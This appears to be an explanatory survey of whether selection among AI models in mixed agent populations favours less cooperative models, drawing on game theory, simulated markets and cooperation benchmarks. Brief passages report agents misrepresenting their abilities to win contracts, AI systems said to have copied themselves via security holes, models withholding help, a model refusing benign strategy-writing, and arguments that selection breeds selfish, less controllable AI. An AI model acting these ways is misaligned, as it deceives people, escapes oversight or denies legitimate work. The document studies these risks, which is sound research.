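# Whether a less cooperative AI model can take over a mixed population of agents

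## Cooperation, selection and mixed populations of AI agents

A mixed population of AI agents is a set of interacting agents built on two or more AI models. Such populations form when people and companies choose their AI suppliers separately and the agents end up in the same market, on the same servers or in the same workplace. The agents may differ in how readily they restrain themselves for the common good. If their owners also drop the models that score badly and copy the ones that score well, the mix will shift, possibly towards models that cooperate less. Most of the tools for predicting the direction of this shift come from evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that biologists and economists use to study how types of behaviour spread.

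*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one online service that can handle only so many at a time. Each assistant can send requests as fast as would suit its user's task, or it can hold back. If too many go fast, the service slows down for everybody. The assistants do not know who the others are and cannot negotiate. They also act too quickly for users to approve each decision, so a user controls little more than the choice of model and the general instructions.

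Suppose the assistants run on models from several providers, and one model tends to take more than its share. Its users finish their work sooner, at least while the other models hold back, and some of their colleagues hear about this and switch. Overuse of this kind has already happened outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues point to crawlers collecting training data for language models, which sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites that some went down. It is harder to establish whether users would switch to the model that takes more, and how far the switching would go.

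### Models, agents and dispositions

A model, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini, is a trained neural network with fixed numerical parameters, called weights. A model family is the set of models from one developer or lineage, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini or Qwen. Members of a family can behave quite differently. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive strategies for a simple game and then had the strategies play it. The strategies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated with one another 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. A result about one Gemini model is therefore weak evidence about another.

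An agent is a model working on someone's behalf, together with its instructions and often tools and a memory. Game theorists use the word more loosely, for anything that picks actions according to a strategy, and much of the research follows their usage. In the work of Willis and colleagues, for example, the agents are short computer programs that a language model wrote before play began. The behavior of these programs is some evidence of the model's strategic leanings, but weaker evidence of how an assistant would act if it could browse the web and spend a company's money.

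A disposition is how a model tends to act in a given kind of situation under a given prompt (the text that instructs the model). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares dispositions to character traits because they can be largely independent of the goal an agent is given and still affect how the agent pursues it.

The definition should include the prompt because it can affect cooperation more than the model does. Willis and colleagues asked models for strategies under either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude. In one of their games, the strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68% of the time under the collective prompts and 8% under the selfish ones. The model also matters, since the same collective prompts produced only 39% cooperation from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports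 a larger role for the model. The models in that study split into an egoistic and an altruistic type, and the split persisted under every prompt variation the researchers tried. A prompt's effect probably depends on how directly it addresses the conflict between self and group, so it is safer to compare models together with their prompts.

### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the agent's own payoff first and its partner's second.

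| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting therefore earns more either way, and two players who both reason like this get 1 each when they could have had 3. Other numbers can be used as long as they keep the same order and two cooperators together earn more than a defector and a cooperator together. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of cooperation among language models, uses 3, 2, 1 and 0, so defecting on a cooperator gains 1 point instead of 2. Raw scores from the two versions are not comparable.

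All this holds for a single round. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly, and each can base its next move on what the other did before. Defecting can then lower a player's later payoffs, because the partner can defect in response.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Every player has one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The pot grows by some factor, and all players share it equally, including those who contributed nothing. With four players and a pot that doubles, each player ends up with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. If three contribute and one keeps its unit, the contributors end up with 1.5 each and the free-rider with 2.5. Each contributed unit returns only half a unit to the player who contributed it, so a player always ends up with more by keeping it.

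The overloaded service is more like this game than like the prisoner's dilemma, because one greedy assistant harms everybody a little. In an anonymous group, a player also can't single out a free-rider for retaliation, as it could with only one partner, because it sees only how many others contributed. If it stops contributing in protest, it hurts the contributors along with the free-rider.

### What selection requires

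Selection here means a change in the models' shares of a population because people copy, keep or buy some models more than others. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) gave the classic account of what selection requires. Individuals must differ (variation), some kinds must survive and multiply faster than others (unequal copying), and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect (inheritance). Lewontin did not tie the argument to genes, so inheritance can also be cultural or, in principle, occur through an organization's purchasing decisions.

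Variation among AI models means that they act differently in the same situation under the same instructions. If every provider's model took the same share of the service, the level of cooperation would not change however often users switched models.

A copy of an AI model resembles the original more closely than offspring resemble their parents, because it runs on the same weights. But the resemblance can be weaker than in biology if the prompt or the model version changes. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) adds that copies also share infrastructure, so one fault can affect them all at once. The prompt has to be copied too for the behaviour to carry over. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, a user who imitates a more successful peer copies both the model and the attitude, which is plausible for colleagues who talk to each other but less so for firms that keep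 their prompts secret. A new version may also behave very differently from the old one. Zúñiga Bolívar found that aggressive strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini earned about 1.05 points a round, compared with 1.81 for those from its predecessor, ChatGPT-4o. When the models could revise their drafts, however, aggressive strategies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned more than those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automatic upgrade can therefore change a population's behaviour even if nobody switches supplier.

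One model is copied more than another only if somebody acts on the difference between them. Hammond and colleagues name developers, consumers and regulators, whose choices determine which models people use, copy or ban. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), humans also decide, at least at first, which systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow. Competition between agents is not enough. If their owners have signed five-year contracts with their suppliers, agents can compete over a quota every day without changing each model's share of the population. Copying must also depend on the agents' payoffs in the dilemma, or on something correlated with them. Buyers who look only at the price per request do select among models, but they favour the greedy one only if it happens to be cheaper.

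None of this requires any model to learn anything. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, reserve the term "Darwinian" for this case, in which inherited behaviours stay fixed and only their shares change. They contrast it with processes in which individuals pass on what they have learned or search for better versions of themselves. Suppose one model cooperates 80% of the time and runs 90 of 100 agents, while another cooperates 20% of the time and runs the other 10. Overall cooperation is 74%. If the owners of 30 agents switch to the less cooperative model, it falls to 56%, but neither model's weights have changed, so a developer who tested either model before and after the switch would find no difference.

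A model can also lose share without shrinking in absolute terms. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. Both multiply freely, but the strain that divides faster makes up a growing share of the total. A cooperative model could likewise gain customers every month while its share falls.

### Beating a partner and beating the average

Under the usual models of selection, an AI model's share of the population grows when its average payoff, or fitness, is above the population's average. Its growth does not depend on whether it earns more than the partners it meets. People easily confuse these two comparisons, but a model can earn more than its partners and still earn less than the population's average.

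In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, a defector that meets a cooperator earns 5 and its partner earns 0, the widest margin the game allows. Two defectors earn 1 each, while two cooperators earn 3 each. A defector therefore never earns less than its partner, but a pair of defectors earns less than a pair of cooperators.

Which of these facts matters more depends on which agents meet and for how long they play. If agents pair up at random and play once, defection wins on both comparisons. In a population that is half cooperators and half defectors, a defector earns 3 points on average and a cooperator 1.5. Repetition can reverse this. Tit for tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents and one permanent defector each play ten rounds with each of the others. The defector beats each tit-for-tat agent 14 points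 to 9, but the tit-for-tat agents earn 30 points each from their own match. They finish with 39 points each, and the defector finishes with 28.

Strategies that language models write can show the same pattern. When Zúñiga Bolívar matched aggressive against cooperative strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini, the aggressive ones scored slightly more, 1.08 points a round to 1.07. Cooperative strategies scored 3.00 points a round against each other.

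The outcome therefore depends heavily on how owners judge success. Hammond and colleagues warn that selecting agents for their performance relative to other agents makes one agent's loss another's gain, and could favour aggression and spite. In the example above, a firm that ranks negotiating agents by which one did better in each negotiation would keep the defector, while a firm that looks at its own earnings would replace it.

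Comparing strategies by having them play each other goes back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in 1979 invited game theorists to submit programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Fourteen programs and one that moved at random played 200 rounds in every pairing, and tit for tat, the simplest of the fourteen, scored the most points. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) ranked the same results by matches won. Tit for tat came last because it can never outscore a partner, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated across all fifteen programs.

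Axelrod's second tournament had 63 strategies, and tit for tat won again. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code running and repeated the tournament 25,000 times; tit for tat won 63% of the runs. They also added newer strategies and found that the original field had been especially favorable to tit for tat. A strategy's score therefore depends on its opponents. Any ranking of AI models by their payoffs can likewise change when the mix of opponents changes.

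### What "dominate" can mean

Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, meaning that a player does better by defecting whatever the partner does. In this sense, "dominates" describes choices within one game. When people say that a model dominates a population, they may mean any of three outcomes.

In the weakest sense of taking over, a type has a larger share of the population than any other type, which can be well short of a majority. In one set of simulations by Willis and colleagues, agents played a public goods game in groups of four, and the most common combination of model and attitude made up 27% of the population at the end. In groups of 64, the most common combination made up 65%.

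Fixation is a stronger outcome, in which one model has replaced all the others. Whether a simulation can reach it depends partly on the simulation's design. Zúñiga Bolívar's runs use populations of 12 agents and stop only when a single type remains, although the types are attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) rather than models. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, a few agents change model or attitude at random in every generation, so lost types keep coming back and the shares keep fluctuating around some level.

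A model can also determine a group's outcome while it is still a small minority. In the public goods game, the collective strategies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are closest to a simple rule of contributing only if all three partners contributed in the last round. If three agents follow exactly that rule and a fourth never contributes, the three contribute one unit each in the first round and then stop, because each has seen a partner hold out. Over twenty rounds, with a pot that doubles, the free-rider earns 21.5 and the others 20.5 each, whereas all four would have earned 40 each if the free-rider had followed the rule too. Axelrod's first tournament had a milder version of this. Rapoport and colleagues note that the two programs that finished ninth and tenth largely determined the order of the eight above them.

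A minority can do this kind of damage before any user has switched models. Takeover in the other two senses needs selection, so the first question about a deployment is whether anyone copies or replaces models in response to what the agents earn. If they do, the next question is how cooperatively each model acts with copies of itself and with the other models, under the prompts actually in use. Researchers can use the payoffs from these interactions to calculate which model spreads and from what starting share. They can then compare the answer with experiments, first in pairs and then in larger groups, where cooperation is harder to defend. The remaining decisions are which rules the agents should interact under and how their owners should select, replace and monitor the models.

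## Checking whether anything selects among the deployed models

Whether selection occurs depends on how each agent came to run on its current model and what would make someone switch it to another. Five processes can shift the models' shares of the population, and a deployment may have several of them or none. The speeds in the table are estimates based on how each process works, and only the estimate for users is supported by market data.

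| Process | What it passes on | What it rewards | How fast it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users switch assistants | The choice of model, seldom the prompt | Price, quality and anything else users notice | Weeks to months |
| Operators copy a successful setup | The prompt and tools, often the model too | The operator's own measure of success | One step per review of results |
| Routing software redirects work | Nothing; one model simply gets more requests | The router's score | Seconds to days |
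| Agents run out of budget | The survivors' setup, if somebody refills the empty places | Income minus costs | Depends on the agents' reserves |
| Developers train on another model's outputs | Part of the behaviour, in new weights | Mostly capability | One training run |

### How a model gains or loses share

Some of the data on switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), a study of its usage records, found that a new model gains users quickly and that its use levels off within weeks. Some releases mainly attract new users and others mainly take demand from competing models, but the older models' shares fall in both cases.

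*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how strongly buyers respond to price. Its preliminary short-run elasticities are just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. That is a modest response, given how easily a customer of such a marketplace can try another model. The paper reports that open-source models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, and that these price differences persist. Buyers also care about capability, but how much they need varies widely between applications, and no single model leads in all of them. The 2026 version of the paper reports that the price of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold and that the leading models and developers change frequently.

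Business customers therefore appear to choose models by price and by how well they do the task. The evidence comes from purchase records, which show buyers' reasons only indirectly and leave out people who use a chatbot on a subscription. The records contain no evidence that buyers notice how a model treats other people's agents. This kind of selection would favor a less cooperative model only if taking more made it look faster, cheaper or better to its own users.

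Demirer and colleagues find that most firms concentrate their use on one model, although the share of firms using several has grown. Agents within a firm will therefore often run on the same model, and agents running on different models will mostly meet when firms interact. A firm that changes supplier may switch all its agents at once, so a model's share of the population can jump rather than grow gradually.

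Operators who copy a successful setup pass on more than users do. If one sales team's agent closes more deals, other teams may copy its instructions, tools and accumulated notes. Lo and Zhao would call the inheritance of such learned improvements Lamarckian, after the theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Simulations in which users imitate higher-earning peers assume a simple version of this process. Copying can also spread a prompt across several models. If that prompt makes agents less cooperative, the whole population becomes less cooperative while each model's share stays the same, and an operator who tracks only those shares will miss the change.

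Routing software chooses which model handles each request. It doesn't copy models, but it can turn a small advantage into a large share of the work. Suppose one model scores 81 on the router's measure and another scores 80. A human buyer might not notice the difference, but a router that always picks the higher scorer sends that model every request. If the router randomly assigns a tenth of requests to keep comparing the two, the model at 80 gets 5% of the work. Which model gains depends on what the score measures. A score based on price and answer quality barely reflects overuse of a shared service, whereas one based on completion time would favour the model that overuses it.

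Agents can also drop out when they run out of money, for example where each has a fixed allowance for computing. This ties a model's share to its payoff more directly than the other processes do, because nobody has to notice the payoff and act on it. If paid work depends on access to the overloaded service, agents that hold back from using it may finish too few jobs to cover their costs. Their departure raises the other models' shares even if nobody replaces them.

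Training a new model on another model's outputs spreads behaviour without copying the model. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compared several ways a language model could reproduce. Copying the weights file is exact and takes little compute. Teaching a new model from an old one's outputs, tested with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, took billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and days of processor time, and transferred only part of the knowledge. Commercial developers have far larger budgets, but they too must check what the new model has learned. They usually want the other model's capability, but the new model may also pick up its disposition to cooperate. If so, that disposition can spread even while the original model loses customers to a cheaper imitation.

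Hintze also points out that perfect copying rules out further evolution, because it produces no new variants. Selection among finished models can only change how common each released model is. Once one model has replaced the others, selection stops until developers release a new model or somebody changes the prompts.

### A simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small economy in which copies of profitable agents replace bankrupt ones. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all agents got the same arithmetic problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before each task.

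Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and output length cost nothing. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each output token cost one unit. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a variation of that survivor's prompt for a new agent. The rewriting instruction mentioned neither accuracy nor cost.

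The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback, and had no memory of earlier rounds, so none could work out what paid and adjust to it. The population could change only because some prompts lasted longer and left more copies.

Agents with the original prompts could quickly go bankrupt in both markets. In the market that fined errors, an agent lost 400 units for each wrong answer and went bankrupt after three in a row. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent using 309 tokens a round, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. At 160 tokens, the average at the end, it would still lose 60 units a round but would last until the seventeenth. An agent could spread its prompt even while losing money, as long as it lost less than the others.

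Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral condition ten times, without payments or bankruptcies. In each round of the neutral condition, two random agents left, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts took their places. In the table, a lineage is the group of agents descended from one of the 20 founders.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left | Largest lineage's share |
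| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The neutral condition tests for bias in the rewriting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 might tend to make any prompt more careful, which would raise accuracy even if no prompt had an advantage. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral runs. The increase was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but the researchers do not rule out some bias. The rewriting may therefore account for about half of the 57-point gain in the market that fined errors. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in that market than in the neutral runs, but token use was not. In the market that charged for tokens, selection outweighed any such bias, since accuracy and token use both ended far below the neutral level.

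In the neutral runs, where nothing favoured any lineage, each founder began with 5% of the population and the largest lineage ended with 32% on average. A lineage can therefore grow by chance, so a growing share is weak evidence of selection when the population is small. With the token charge, however, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder in eight of ten runs, which never happened in the neutral runs.

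When errors were penalized, some of the evolved prompts included instructions to double-check calculations and work step by step. When token use was penalized, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another included the line "Silence is mandatory".

### Selection on one trait can move another

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market put no price on accuracy. Biologists call two characteristics correlated traits if they change together under selection because they have a common basis. Accuracy and token use are linked here because a model usually has to write out the steps of a long multiplication to get it right. The correlation between them was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition. Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that the link is a property of the model and that selection did not create it.

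Cooperation could change in the same way. A company that chooses models purely on cost per task would select for overuse if the cheaper models took more from shared services, and for restraint if they took less. The direction depends on how cooperation correlates with price, speed and capability across the models on offer, which the operator has to measure.

Pilgrim and colleagues think poor performers are less likely to stay in use where somebody checks the work. A buyer who checks sums would soon stop using a calculator that gave no answers. Overuse of a shared resource is harder to catch because the buyer's own task still succeeds and most of the harm is to other people.

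The simulation provides less evidence about competition between models, because all agents used a single model and the experiment demonstrates selection among prompts. The agents also did not trade or share a resource, so they faced no social dilemma, and the results do not show whether cooperation would rise or fall. In a pilot, the researchers adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. They fairly describe the work as an example of conditions that are sufficient for such evolution, but it does not show how often real markets meet those conditions.

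### Does selection favour selfish AI?

The best-known argument that selection acts on deployed models is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that increase its own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not it has any selfish intent.

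For the first premise, Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's conditions and argues that AI will meet all of them. Developers and users will want many different agents. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, even when trained from scratch, because developers reuse datasets, architectures and training environments. Some agents will also spread more than others. For the second premise, Hendrycks compares an agent that follows the rule "never break the law" with one that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it should do at least as well. Hendrycks also argues that a few careful developers would not solve the problem, because less altruistic agents from other developers would outcompete theirs.

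How well this applies depends on the selection process. It fits the budget rule, because an agent that profits from breaking a rule and escapes the penalty lasts longer. It fits user switching only where users benefit from the agent's conduct, or think they do; Hendrycks notes that merely appearing useful can also help a product spread. It does not fit a router that scores only price and answer quality, because profiting from broken rules does not improve an agent's score. Hendrycks is also concerned mainly with AI acting against humans, but an assistant that floods a shared service for its user may be fully obeying that user. A population can therefore become less cooperative without becoming selfish in the sense Hendrycks fears most.

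In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this. Dog breeding satisfies them too, and has produced many meek and obedient animals. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard, so AI is domesticated, and people can select against selfishness. Competition need not prevent this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish unsafe airlines.

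Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also allow that market competition can lead to results none of the participants intended.

For mixed populations, this last concession matters more than the general reassurance, because domestication protects owners from their own agents much better than from other people's. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, which gives other customers a strong reason to go elsewhere. But an assistant that takes more than its share benefits its owner and mostly harms other people's agents. In the overloaded-service example, every owner could carefully select for an assistant that obeys instructions and finishes early, and the service could still slow down for everybody.

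In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They consider breeding risky as well. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur that had no bearing on whether humans could control them, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may erode control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the paper, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. This is the correlated-traits problem again, since selecting for capability also changes controllability. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics favour resistant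 bacteria.

Against Boudry and Friederich, they argue that control over AI is not centralized. AI systems are easy to copy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which ones spread. Even if developers select for docility, downstream platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the traditional crops and breeds without a central plan, and their differing tastes led to variety. He expects that having many selectors will make it less likely that one selfish type of AI dominates everywhere.

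Most of the five processes resemble Boudry's picture more than an ecosystem without human control. Users, operators and developers choose deliberately, and even a router applies a score that somebody wrote. The market data also support the point about variety, since no model leads in all uses. But varied tastes do not prevent convergence on qualities that all buyers want. Buyers who disagree about writing style or price may all want their work done sooner, and where a shared resource is scarce, that common wish can favour overuse in every part of the market. Of the five, the budget rule could come closest to an ecosystem, if software removed the failures and copied the survivors with no person reviewing the results.

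Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied in July (*Reply to Boudry*, 2026) that breeding can fail because breeders judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited reports that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit prompting by exploiting security holes. They argue that the stakes are high enough for regulators to act before there is scientific certainty.

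Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes the point about outward behaviour and adds that breeders selected this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. But operators can select only on behaviour that somebody observes, and testing one agent alone will not show how it treats others when a resource runs short.

If AI systems copied themselves, that would add a sixth process to the list, in which no owner chooses anything. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree mainly about how near the danger is. We can judge the current mix of models in a market without settling that disagreement, because the models' shares can shift even when people do all the copying.

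Boudry also claims that once a language model is in use, its future spread does not depend on how successfully it "deceives" anyone, so there is no feedback of the kind that shaped living things. Operators can check this claim, which is too general. In the simulated market, the prompts of profitable agents were copied more, although no agent aimed to spread. If an operator copies the setup of the agent that won the most contracts, and that agent won them by misleading customers, then deception affects what spreads. If nobody copies or buys on the basis of such results, Boudry is right about that deployment.

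### Signs that nothing is selecting

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess whether a system of agents contains a working evolutionary loop. They would look for five properties:

- agents that can replicate or start new instances on their own;
- prompts, memories, tools or code that persist and can be inherited;
- ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning;
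- selection pressures, for example from market performance or benchmarks;
- access to the outside environment through browsers, cloud resources and the like.

The list suits the danger that Müller and colleagues describe, but models' shares can change without everything on it, since users can copy agents and no agent needs to act on its own. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories and configurations. An operator with these records and each agent's earnings can test for selection directly.

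Suppose a company runs 200 agents and records every quarter what each one earned and whether it changed model. If 10% of the lower-earning half and 10% of the higher-earning half changed model, low earnings did not prompt the changes. If the new models were also no more likely to be the ones that had been earning well, payoffs had no visible effect on the changes. A single quarter has too few changes to prove much, so the company should look for the same pattern over several quarters or in several departments. The neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues show how much a model's share can move by chance.

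An operator can often tell without statistics whether selection is possible. If all agents run on one model with one prompt, there are no variants to select among. If the people who choose models never see what the agents earn, or anything correlated with it, payoffs cannot influence their choices. The same holds if a head office assigns models by department, or if prices and release dates explain every change. Selection also needs time. If the provider replaces its models every six months and the owners review their choice once a year, an agent's model will usually be replaced before anyone acts on its results.

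Falling cooperation is not enough to show selection either, because individual agents can adapt while each model's share of the population stays the same. Pilgrim and colleagues contrast their design with an experiment on such adaptation, in which bidding agents rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results and began misrepresenting their abilities in order to win contracts.

If none of the five processes responds to payoffs, or to anything that varies with them, calculations that predict which model will spread do not apply. Contracts, prices and release schedules then determine the mix of models, and the operator can take that mix as given when working out how well the agents will cooperate.

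## Measuring how cooperative each model is

If owners do respond to what their agents earn, the next step is to find out how each model behaves in a social dilemma. Researchers mostly either ask the model for each move as it plays a game, or ask it to write a complete strategy beforehand and have a computer play that strategy. With both methods, easily overlooked details of the test can affect the results.

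### Asking for each move

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In every round, the prompt gave the rules, the payoffs, the full history and the total number of rounds, and asked the model to choose between two neutral letters, such as J and F. The letters changed from trial to trial so that a preference for one letter would not be mistaken for cooperation.

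Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games of coordination and competition, so skill at games is a poor predictor of how cooperative a model is.

The overall cooperation rate doesn't show how a model responds to its opponent, so Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after its opponent had defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time in the first case and 4.5% in the second, which is close to tit for tat. GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its opponent did. A model can also behave differently in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine but never in round ten, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Last-round behavior matters to an operator whose agents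 deal with a partner under a contract that is about to end.

A reciprocating model's cooperation rate also depends on its opponents. Over ten rounds, tit for tat cooperates ten times with a partner that always cooperates and only once with a partner that always defects. In Affonso's comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time and the larger Claude models about 70%, which Affonso reads as a sign that cooperation grows with capability. But some of the gap may come from the opponents. Haiku also played against 15 other models, at least three of which defected almost unconditionally, while the larger models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit for tat and always defect, with one trial per combination.

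Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this problem by asking each model what it would do in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times. The five resulting cooperation rates define a strategy with a memory of one round, and anyone can use them to calculate how the model would do against an opponent it has never met.

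All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and four of them always cooperated in the first round. They differed in how they responded to defection. GPT-4o never cooperated after a round in which either side had defected. Claude Sonnet 4 defected after its partner had exploited it but cooperated again after a round of mutual defection, a strategy known as Forgiver. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated about a quarter of the time even after being exploited. Considering only the previous round misses some behavior, however. When the prompt showed two past rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 defected even after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that.

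Two tests of the same model can give very different results. Pal and colleagues also had the models play ten-round matches against each other, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round, even when the prompt said that the tenth would be the last. In Affonso's tests, the same model cooperated 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after its opponent had defected. Both studies used the same payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, but Affonso pooled several kinds of game, used a setting that makes a model's answers more varied, and included opponents that defect. Nobody has worked out which of these differences matters, so neither result shows how cooperative the model is in general.

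A low cooperation rate can also mean that the model misunderstood the game. *Nicer Than Humans*, a study of Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, therefore checked whether each model understood the rules and could read the record of past rounds. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) tried to separate unwillingness from inability in tasks where agents lost nothing by helping. It searched 8,807 pieces of the agents' private reasoning for plans to withhold help. OpenAI's o3 often wrote about leverage and bargaining positions. GPT-4.1 mini also did badly, but its reasoning contained hardly any such plans, and the researchers attributed its failures to a lack of competence. An operator might correct o3's behaviour with a better instruction, but GPT-4.1 mini would need to be better at the task.

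### Asking for a complete strategy

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked for complete strategies instead of single moves because earlier research had found that language models handle single moves badly. For example, models could fail to notice that an opponent was mirroring them. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described strategies in words, ChatGPT-4o turned all the descriptions into Python programs, and the programs played each other for 1,000 rounds per match.

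Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles. The default prompt explained the game directly. The "refine" prompt added a step in which the model criticised and rewrote its strategy. The "prose" prompt disguised the game as a story, such as a negotiation over trade rules, and only later asked for a strategy for the game itself.

Programs are easy to run in large numbers, and a user can inspect one before letting it act. The method suits agents that follow rules written in advance better than it suits assistants that decide as they go.

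A model that writes ruthless strategies when asked to be aggressive may just be good at following instructions and may be no less cooperative in ordinary use. The neutral strategies are better evidence of a model's default disposition, and both models' neutral strategies cooperated with each other in almost every round. Refusals can also distort the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often declined to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics sharing their findings, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

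Translating strategies into code adds another source of error, because a badly coded strategy can look uncooperative. In the May 2026 follow-up, Zúñiga Bolívar had each provider's own model code its strategies, which mixes coding skill with disposition. The August follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), used GPT-5.4 Mini to code every strategy. It attributes the same flaw to the 2025 study, but that study had also used a single model for all the coding.

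### How the goal, the wording and errors change the result

Adding one sentence about the goal to the prompt can make a cooperative model defect. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to their neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to almost always defecting, while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated under some conditions. All five models almost always defected when told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, and all five played a strategy close to Forgiver when told to "Think about fair outcomes".

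Companies usually tell their agents to get a good result for the company, so a test that gives the model no goal may overestimate how cooperative the model will be in deployment. Constant defection is also often a poor way to maximize points in a long game.

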